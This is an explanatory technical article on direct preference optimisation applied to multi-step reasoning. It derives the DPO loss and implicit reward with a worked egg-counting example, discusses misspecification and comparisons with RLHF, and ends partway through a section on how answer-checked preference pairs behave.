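# Direct preference optimisation for multi-step reasoning: trajectory preference labels and the implicit reward

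## Reasoning traces, reward models and preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs, labelled to show which output in each pair is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and tested it on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. Developers have since applied it to multi-step reasoning, in which a model solves problems in mathematics, coding or logic by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. The Olmo 3 Think models are a recent example. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version was trained first on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then with DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and then with reinforcement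 learning.

A reasoning trace consists of the written-out steps and the final answer. A complete trace, from the first token after the prompt to the last, is called a trajectory or a solution. The label on a pair of solutions usually records only which one reached the right answer, and it is not obvious what a model can learn from it about the steps in between.

### The probability of a whole solution

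Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Given the text so far, a model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Generation consists of drawing one token from that distribution, appending it and repeating. The probability of a complete solution $y$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, given a prompt $x$, is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

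Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, start from this product and treat the language model as a policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The same model can also be described by treating the whole solution as a single action with probability $\pi(y\mid x)$.

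For example, suppose a model is asked how many unbroken eggs are left when there are 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 eggs break. Suppose also that it can write only three solutions.

| Solution | Text | Probability | Final answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×12=36, 36−5=31 | 0.5 | right | right, right |
| B | 3×12=36, 36−5=30 | 0.3 | wrong | right, wrong |
| C | 3×12=35, 35−5=31 | 0.2 | right | wrong, wrong |

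A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of solutions, but this example has only three, so the sums can be done by hand. If each number counts as one token, the table also gives the probability of each number the model writes. The model writes 36 as the first product with probability 0.8, since both A and B begin that way, and 35 with probability 0.2. After "3×12=36, 36−5=" it writes 31 with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 30 with probability 0.375. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.625 gives the 0.5 for solution A. A model that samples from this table gives the right final answer 70% of the time.

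### Supervised fine-tuning and the reference model

Training begins with a model that has learned to predict the next token on a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a smaller set of prompts with good responses, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the log-probability of those responses. Every token in a response receives equal weight, so a routine phrase counts as much as the number on which the whole solution depends. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show this in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* by writing out the gradient.

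Supervised fine-tuning does not directly use bad solutions. One variant samples several responses from the fine-tuned model, checks the answers and trains only on the correct ones. In the egg example, it would keep A and C and discard B. Preference training also uses B, because each pair needs a worse solution to compare with the better one.

Before preference training starts, developers usually freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model. This copy is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the probabilities in the table are the reference model's. The policy $\pi$ starts out identical to it and then moves. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

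$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If training moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), shifting probability from B to A, the divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) + 0.2 log(1), or about 0.126 with natural logarithms.

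Swapping the two models in the formula changes the result, to about 0.161 in this example. With the policy first, the divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an output to which the reference model assigns zero probability. Wang and colleagues see this as protection against degenerate text. It also means that the penalty discourages the policy from adopting solutions that the reference model would almost never write, however good they are.

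### The older pipeline: fine-tuning, a reward model, reinforcement learning

DPO shortens an earlier three-stage procedure. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version of that procedure, which turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by human labellers. Labellers then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These comparisons were used to train a reward model, a separate language model whose last layer was replaced so that it gave a prompt and response a single score instead of producing next-token probabilities. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 31,000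 further prompts. The policy wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the policy towards responses with higher scores. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

Why collect comparisons when the aim is a score? Ziegler and colleagues report that people found it hard to give consistent absolute numbers, and that in synthetic tests comparisons worked almost as well. To get from comparisons to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also underlies rating systems in chess. It gives each competing item a positive strength and sets an item's chance of winning equal to its share of the combined strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*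 (2025) sets out the usual next step, which is to write each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any real number. For two responses to the same prompt:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95.

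The formula allows for disagreement among judges, which is common. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies the same model to pairs of whole trajectories and interprets it as describing how a noisy or unreliable labeller answers. The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward.

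Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which shrinks as the reward model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one. The reinforcement learning stage then looks for a policy with high reward that stays close to the reference model:

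$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The expectation averages over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. In the egg problem, let a correct final answer earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The reference model then has an expected reward of 0.7, and the shifted policy (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) has 0.9. The reference model incurs no penalty, so it also scores 0.7 on the full objective. With $\beta=1$ the shifted policy scores 0.9 − 0.126 = 0.774, which is better than the reference model, but with $\beta=2$ it scores about 0.649, which is worse.

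Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied. It also keeps them within the range of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable, since that model was trained on samples from the reference model and may score unfamiliar text inaccurately. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

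Reinforcement learning with a reward model takes a lot of memory and computation. Wang and colleagues count four models that must be in memory at once (the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward), and the policy must keep generating new text throughout training. DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, and fits the policy directly to the preference pairs with a loss of the same logistic form as the reward model's.

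### What is different about reasoning

Ouyang and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning set-up as a bandit environment, in which the model gives one response to a prompt, the reward model returns one number, and the episode ends. A worked solution also fits this description if it is treated as one long response, but it has a structure that most chat replies lack.

The steps of a reasoning trace depend on one another, so a single logical error can ruin everything that follows it, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) stresses. In a friendly reply, by contrast, a weak sentence leaves the rest mostly intact.

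The result can often also be checked without a human judge. Every final answer in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, is an integer, so Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022) could grade answers by comparing strings. For code, a program can run tests. Online training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it needs no learned reward model.

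A solution may run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, but the check comes only at the end and gives one bit of information. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens or steps made the solution succeed or fail.

### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward scores only the final result, in the simplest case giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A process reward scores each intermediate step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the process reward of a solution as a sum over its steps. With one point for each correct step, the egg solutions A, B and C earn 2, 1 and 0, while their outcome rewards are 1, 0 and 1. Summing is a convention. Lightman and colleagues instead score a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which they compute by multiplying the step probabilities. Under this method, B and C both score zero.

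*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines two kinds of learned reward model. An outcome reward model takes a problem and a full solution and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model takes the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and outputs the probability that the current step is correct. The names describe what a model predicts, not what data it learned from, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that one can train a process reward model without step-by-step labels.

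Labelling steps by hand takes considerable work. Lightman and colleagues had people mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, which produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. Step labels therefore add information to a "correct" or "incorrect" verdict only when the solution is wrong, by showing where the first mistake is, such as the second step in solution B.

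Whether step labels justify the extra labelling effort seems to depend on the task. On GSM8K, Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers. Without reward models, training on answer correctness alone left 23.5% of answers wrong, against 22.3% for training on human-written solutions. Lightman and colleagues used a stronger base model, far more feedback and the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, and found a clear advantage for step labels. On recent science and mathematics exams, their process reward model picked a correct solution out of 100 samples for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model. Because those two models had different training sets, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels. In a smaller experiment, they trained both kinds of model on identical solutions, with a large process reward model standing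 in for the human labellers, and step labels again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues tested how well the reward models select among finished solutions, but did not use the scores to train the model that writes the solutions.

### From checked answers to preference pairs

A checker for final answers makes preference pairs easy to produce. A developer samples several solutions to one problem from a model, checks each answer, and pairs a solution that passed (the chosen one) with one that failed (the rejected one). The resulting label is trajectory-level, meaning that it compares whole solutions without identifying which step made one better. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* therefore treats preferences between trajectories as an extension of outcome supervision.

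Some reasoning pairs are made without checking answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes building pairs for the Think models using delta learning, the principle that a pair's usefulness depends mainly on the gap in quality between its two responses. The developers had responses that no longer helped the model in supervised fine-tuning. When they paired these with even worse responses, the model could again learn from the contrast.

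In the eggs example, two independent draws from the reference model give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. The other 58% of the time, an answer checker produces no preference pair. B is the only solution with a wrong answer, so every pair has B as the rejected solution and either A or C as the chosen one. A and C are never paired with each other because the checker marks both correct.

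## The derivation of DPO from reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the same KL-penalised objective that RLHF maximises. They solve for the optimal policy, rearrange the solution to express the reward in terms of that policy, and substitute the result into the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting loss depends only on the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs.

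### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is a sum over all possible solutions:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\Big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

A reward $r$ equals $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, so the three terms in the bracket combine into one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

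This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator added up to 1 over all solutions. In general they add up to some other number, the partition function $Z(x)$. Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

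$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the only policy that maximises the objective. The maximum value is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

The best policy therefore multiplies the reference probability of each solution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. In the egg example, the reward is still 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta=0.5$, solutions A and C get a factor of $e^2$, about 7.39, and B gets a factor of 1. The products are 3.69 for A, 0.30 for B and 1.48 for C, so their sum $Z$ is about 5.47. Dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of about 0.675, 0.055 and 0.270. The share of right answers rises from 70% to 94.5%. The objective is about 0.850, compared with 0.7 for the reference model and 0.837 for the policy (0.7, 0.1,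 0.2).

A and C have the same reward, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 5 to 2. Both grow by 35%, although both steps in C are wrong.

A smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger. B's probability would be 0.136 with $\beta=1$ and about 0.00002 with $\beta=0.1$, which Rafailov and colleagues use by default.

Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for $\pi^*$ to earlier work on reinforcement learning. The formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of just 100 tokens.

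### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids computing $Z(x)$ by using the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term on the right is the implicit reward. Any policy $\pi$ has one, whether or not anyone trained it with DPO:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

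The bracket equals the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, or log-ratio for short. The implicit reward is positive for solutions that the policy makes more probable than the reference model does, and negative for those it makes less probable. These are the values for the best policy in the egg example:

| Solution | Reward | Reference probability | Probability under $\pi^*$ | Implicit reward |
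|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.15 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.055 | −0.85 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 0.270 | 0.15 |

The implicit rewards of a right and a wrong solution differ by 1, as the original rewards do, but each implicit reward is lower than the original by $\beta\log Z$, about 0.85.

For training on pairs, the level does not matter. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and two solutions to the same prompt share the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels:

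$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

No reward function and no partition function remain. Rafailov and colleagues show that the same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses.

### The loss and its gradient

The last step is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and to choose the parameters that make the observed preferences as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

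$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from the older pipeline, with $\hat r$, the implicit reward of $\pi_\theta$, in place of a separate model's score. Computing it for a pair requires the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions under both the policy and the reference model. The policy does not have to generate text during training.

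When training starts, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss grows fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

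The bracket on the right contains one term that pushes the chosen solution's log-probability up and another that pushes the rejected solution's down. The factor in front of it is a weight equal to the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected solution is preferred to the chosen one. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 when the chosen solution's implicit reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.95 when it is 3 lower. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward still puts in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing the weight can make the language model degenerate.

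The weight also explains where training converges. Suppose noisy labellers compare A and B according to the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B. They prefer A in 73.1% of comparisons and B in 26.9%. At the optimum, pairs with A as the chosen solution have a weight of 0.269, and pairs with B as the chosen solution have a weight of 0.731. Frequency times weight is the same for both kinds of pair, so their gradient contributions cancel. An answer checker never prefers B, so its labels provide no opposing contribution. The next section discusses this case.

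### Which rewards a log-ratio can express

Writing the reward as a log-ratio could in principle rule out some reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues show that it rules out none that matter for this problem. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

$$r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=f(x)$$

Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, because $f(x)$ cancels within a pair just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ does. They also lead to the same best policy, because adding $f(x)$ to the reward multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and its denominator $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$.

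The DPO representation theorem groups reward functions into equivalence classes, where two functions are equivalent if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt. If $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every solution a non-zero probability, each class contains exactly one reward function of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt, from any member of the class gives this function. It is unique because if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both gave log-ratios in the same class, then $\pi'$ would equal $\pi$ times $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and since both sum to 1 over all solutions, the factor must be 1.

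In the egg example, the rewards (1, 0, 1), (11, 10, 11) and (0.15, −0.85, 0.15) for A, B and C all belong to one class. Only the last set is a log-ratio. The log-ratio form thus loses no generality as far as preferences and best policies are concerned, but it does fix the level of the reward, and that level depends on how hard the problem is for the reference model. With the same rewards and $\beta=0.5$, the best policy has these implicit rewards:

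| Share of right answers from the reference model | Implicit reward of a right solution | Implicit reward of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| 70% | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| 99% | 0.004 | −0.996 |

The implicit reward omits the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as the soft value of the prompt, meaning the reward attainable from it after subtracting the KL penalty. An implicit reward close to zero can therefore belong to a correct solution of an easy problem or an incorrect solution of a hard one.

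### Premises about the reference model, the prompt and the labels

The derivation shows that DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same optimum if five premises hold. The reference model must be fixed and give nonzero probability to every solution considered. Both solutions in a pair must answer the same prompt. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The policy must be able to express the optimum, and the data must be sufficient to determine the preference probabilities.

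Language models almost automatically meet the condition on non-zero probability, because their output layer gives every token at least a tiny probability. The size of the reference model's probability still affects the result. For example, if the reference model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and the rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy solves it in only 13% with $\beta=0.5$, but in 99.8% with $\beta=0.1$. When another model wrote the preference pairs, the reference model may assign both solutions a low probability. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch, when no suitable fine-tuned model is available, by first training the reference model on the chosen responses.

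Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a separate reward model only if the RLHF optimum gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition fails when the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen response by at least the reward difference divided by $\beta$.

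The problem with a 2% success rate is such a case if it has just one right and one wrong solution. At $\beta=0.5$, the best policy gives the right solution a probability of 0.131 and the wrong one 0.869, so it still prefers the wrong one. The difference between their implicit rewards is 0.5 × [log(0.131/0.02) − log(0.869/0.98)] = 1, which equals the true difference. The identity behind DPO holds whichever solution ends up more probable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also prefer the rejected response here. Their objection therefore applies to the objective that RLHF and DPO share when the reference model is poor, and does not show that the two methods have different optima.

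The paper proposing constrained preference optimisation correctly notes that a policy can lower the DPO loss and still give the rejected response more probability than the chosen one. It also claims that the gradient is weak when the reference model strongly favours the rejected response. This is not true at the start of training, when the weight is 0.5 for every pair, though the weight does shrink as the policy moves towards the chosen response. Constrained preference optimisation changes the objective by adding constraints that push the optimum to favour the chosen response.

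With long solutions, it often matters little which of two particular texts is more probable. If each token lowers the log-probability by 0.3 on average, a chosen solution of 400 tokens starts with a log-probability 60 lower than that of a rejected solution of 200 tokens. A reward difference of 1 at $\beta=0.1$ reduces this gap by only 10. The chosen solution therefore stays much less probable than the rejected one, even if correct solutions together gain most of the probability.

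The two solutions in a pair must share a prompt, or the partition functions would not cancel. This is easy to arrange when developers sample several solutions to each problem. If a pair instead combined a correct solution to the 99% problem in the table above with a wrong solution to the 1% problem, the true rewards would differ by 1, but the implicit rewards under the optimal policy would differ by only about 0.035. Training on that pair with the DPO loss would widen this gap and so push the policy away from the optimum.

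The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preference probability is a logistic function of the reward difference, so a solution with reward 1 must lose to one with reward 0 in about 27% of comparisons. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) relaxes this assumption by leaving the shape of the function open. Its guarantees still require that the policy be able to express the optimum exactly.

### When the policy cannot express the optimum

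The derivation maximises over all probability distributions, but an actual network can produce only those that some setting of its parameters yields, which form its policy class. The network has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines what happens when the optimum lies outside the policy class. An estimator is misspecified when none of the candidates it chooses from is the true one, and here the candidates are the implicit rewards that the network can express.

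Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO selects the candidate reward whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each comparison weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the true reward is among the candidates, up to a function of the prompt, the weights make no difference because one candidate fits every comparison perfectly. Otherwise, no candidate fits them all, and the mix of pairs in the dataset determines which comparisons DPO gets right.

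They construct a small example in which the compromise goes badly wrong, with three responses, F, G and H, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta=0$, which makes all three equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes F more probable and G less probable, so no value of $\theta$ can favour both F and G over H by the right amounts.

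Suppose nearly all the data compare F with H. Labellers usually prefer F, so DPO raises $\theta$ to fit these comparisons, which also lowers the probability of G. The table shows the result for $\beta=10$ when the data contain only one type of comparison.

| Comparisons in the data | $\theta$ | Probability of F, G, H | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference model) | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 |
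| F with H | 0.10 | 0.367, 0.301, 0.332 | 0.968 |
| F with G | −0.05 | 0.317, 0.350, 0.333 | 1.017 |

Training on comparisons of F with H leaves the policy worse than the reference model, even with labels from the true reward, unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Maximising the true reward with the KL penalty would set $\theta$ to about −0.05, the same value that training on comparisons of F with G produces.

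The general results of Gopalan and colleagues rely on an approximation that is accurate when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model. Practitioners often use values around 0.1, but the example does not need the approximation. At $\beta=0.1$, comparisons of F with H would raise $\theta$ to 10 and move almost all the probability to F.

#### The proposed remedy

AuxDPO adds an adjustable correction $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data, so that the fitted reward can match preferences that the policy alone cannot express. Unrestricted corrections could fit all the preferences without any change to the policy. AuxDPO therefore penalises corrections that would change the direction in which reinforcement learning moves the parameters. The penalty pushes the average of $\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over prompts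 and reference-model responses towards zero.

In the example, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0). The policy can express the first part with $\theta=-0.05$. The second part raises F and G equally, which no change in $\theta$ can do, so the correction absorbs it. As long as the comparisons in the data link all three responses, AuxDPO arrives at the same $\theta$ whatever the proportions.

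Gopalan and colleagues tested the method on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions in many subjects, by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 25.4% to 46.6% with DPO and to about 52% with AuxDPO. The gap was smaller on the mathematics questions, where DPO reached 29.0% and AuxDPO 30.8%. When the training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, overall accuracy was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO.

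These pairs compare answers to multiple-choice questions, not long worked solutions. The experiments also compare AuxDPO with DPO and two DPO variants, but do not include a run of two-stage RLHF. They show that the corrections help, but not that the corrections do so by bringing the policy closer to the RLHF optimum.

#### When the reward model is also limited

Gopalan and colleagues assume that RLHF starts from an accurate reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop that assumption and compare RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They score both on the true reward minus the KL penalty.

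| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | either can be better |

A limited policy class does not always favour RLHF. If neither the policy model nor the reward model is adequate but both can express exactly the same reward functions, RLHF and DPO again perform equally. Shi and colleagues also examined online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy during training. When only the policy is limited, online DPO cannot outperform RLHF, and in some cases it does no better than ordinary DPO.

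They checked the predictions on safety preferences with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). RLHF did better than online DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, but worse when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

The left-hand column applies to problems with checkable answers, because the checker supplies the true reward. In that column, a limited policy can put DPO at a disadvantage but never at an advantage.

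The policy is probably also harder to get right than the reward. Checking the egg problem means comparing one number with 31, but the best policy must assign suitable probabilities to every token that could lead there. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call this difference in difficulty a generation-verification gap. They point out that a reward model can lose information from the preference data but cannot add any. Of the explanations they tested for the success of reinforcement learning, they found most support for the one based on this gap. According to this explanation, a simple reward model is easy to learn, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple reward models.

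### What finite data change

If all five premises hold, DPO and RLHF have exactly the same optimum. This does not imply that either method gets close to that optimum with a given number of preference pairs or training steps.

The data do not need to contain every possible comparison. In the egg example, comparisons of A with B and of C with B also determine how A relates to C. For a real problem, though, most possible solutions never appear in any pair. The loss does not directly constrain their probabilities, which change as a side effect of training on other solutions.

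Guarantees for finite datasets are easiest to obtain for log-linear policies, in which each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising term. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, the DPO loss for these policies is strongly convex and so has a single minimum. The paper then derives bounds for the policy at that minimum. The loss is not convex for policies in general, so training may not reach the global minimum.

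Even when both models are expressive enough, DPO may require more data than learning a reward model. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token outputs in which the reward depends on $k$ out of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this sparsity can reduce its squared error to the order of $k\log d/n$. For DPO, no estimator can do better than the order of $d/n$ once the dataset is large enough. This is because the implicit reward of the first token must also reflect which second tokens the reference model is likely to generate, which makes it depend on features that the true reward does not.

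The size of the advantage depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which a good reward model needed 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 4,096 features, $k\log d$ would then be between 35% and 62% of $d$, a saving of at most a factor of two or three, ignoring the unknown constants. In a simpler model that treats the whole response as one action with a linear reward, they find no difference in data requirements.

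Results from training runs are mixed. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 safety comparisons and found that explicit reward models did better than the implicit reward as the dataset shrank. In the sentiment experiment of Rafailov and colleagues, however, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence across 22 training runs. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's lead in that paper to a weak reward model, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the runs in which PPO received the true reward from the sentiment classifier. In those runs, PPO must have fallen short of the optimum of its own objective.

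## What a preference between two whole solutions asserts

DPO's derivation takes preference pairs as given. In reasoning data, a program usually creates these pairs by checking final answers against an answer key. DPO then treats each result as a noisy preference for one whole solution over another. Whether this is justified depends on how the labels are produced and how else the two solutions differ.

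### How answer checks produce pairs

In *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the usual procedure of sampling, checking and pairing to text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a question about a database into an SQL query. They sampled 16 outputs per training question, counted a query as correct if it returned the same records as the reference query, and kept one random pair per question.

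A question yields no pair if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong. Bird, the main benchmark, has 9,428 training questions, but only about 1,500 to 2,500 of them produced a pair. On Spider, an easier benchmark with 7,000 training questions, the same procedure left only 100 to 300 pairs.

If a developer draws $n$ independent samples from a model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one correct and one incorrect solution is $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$. With 16 samples, this chance is 99.7% for a success rate of 0.7, but about 15% for a success rate of 0.01 or 0.99. The pairs therefore come mostly from problems that the model sometimes solves. Taking one pair per problem gives a problem solved once in 16 attempts the same weight as one solved 15 times.

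Even when a problem yields a preference pair, the checker cannot label every possible comparison. If 11 of 16 solutions are correct, only 55 of the 120 possible pairs join a correct solution to an incorrect one. The checker cannot label the other 65, of which 55 join two correct solutions and 10 join two incorrect ones. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a solution with sound derivations and one arithmetic slip therefore receives the same reject label as a fundamentally flawed one.

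### Labels without noise

With rewards of 1 and 0, the Bradley-Terry model gives the correct solution a 73% chance of winning a comparison, but an answer checker picks it every time. Only an infinite reward difference gives a 100% win rate, so the DPO loss on such pairs keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows, without reaching a minimum at any finite gap. The table shows this for the egg problem with $\beta=0.5$, assuming A and C stay in the ratio 5 to 2.

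| Gap in implicit reward | Loss per pair | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 0.693 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |

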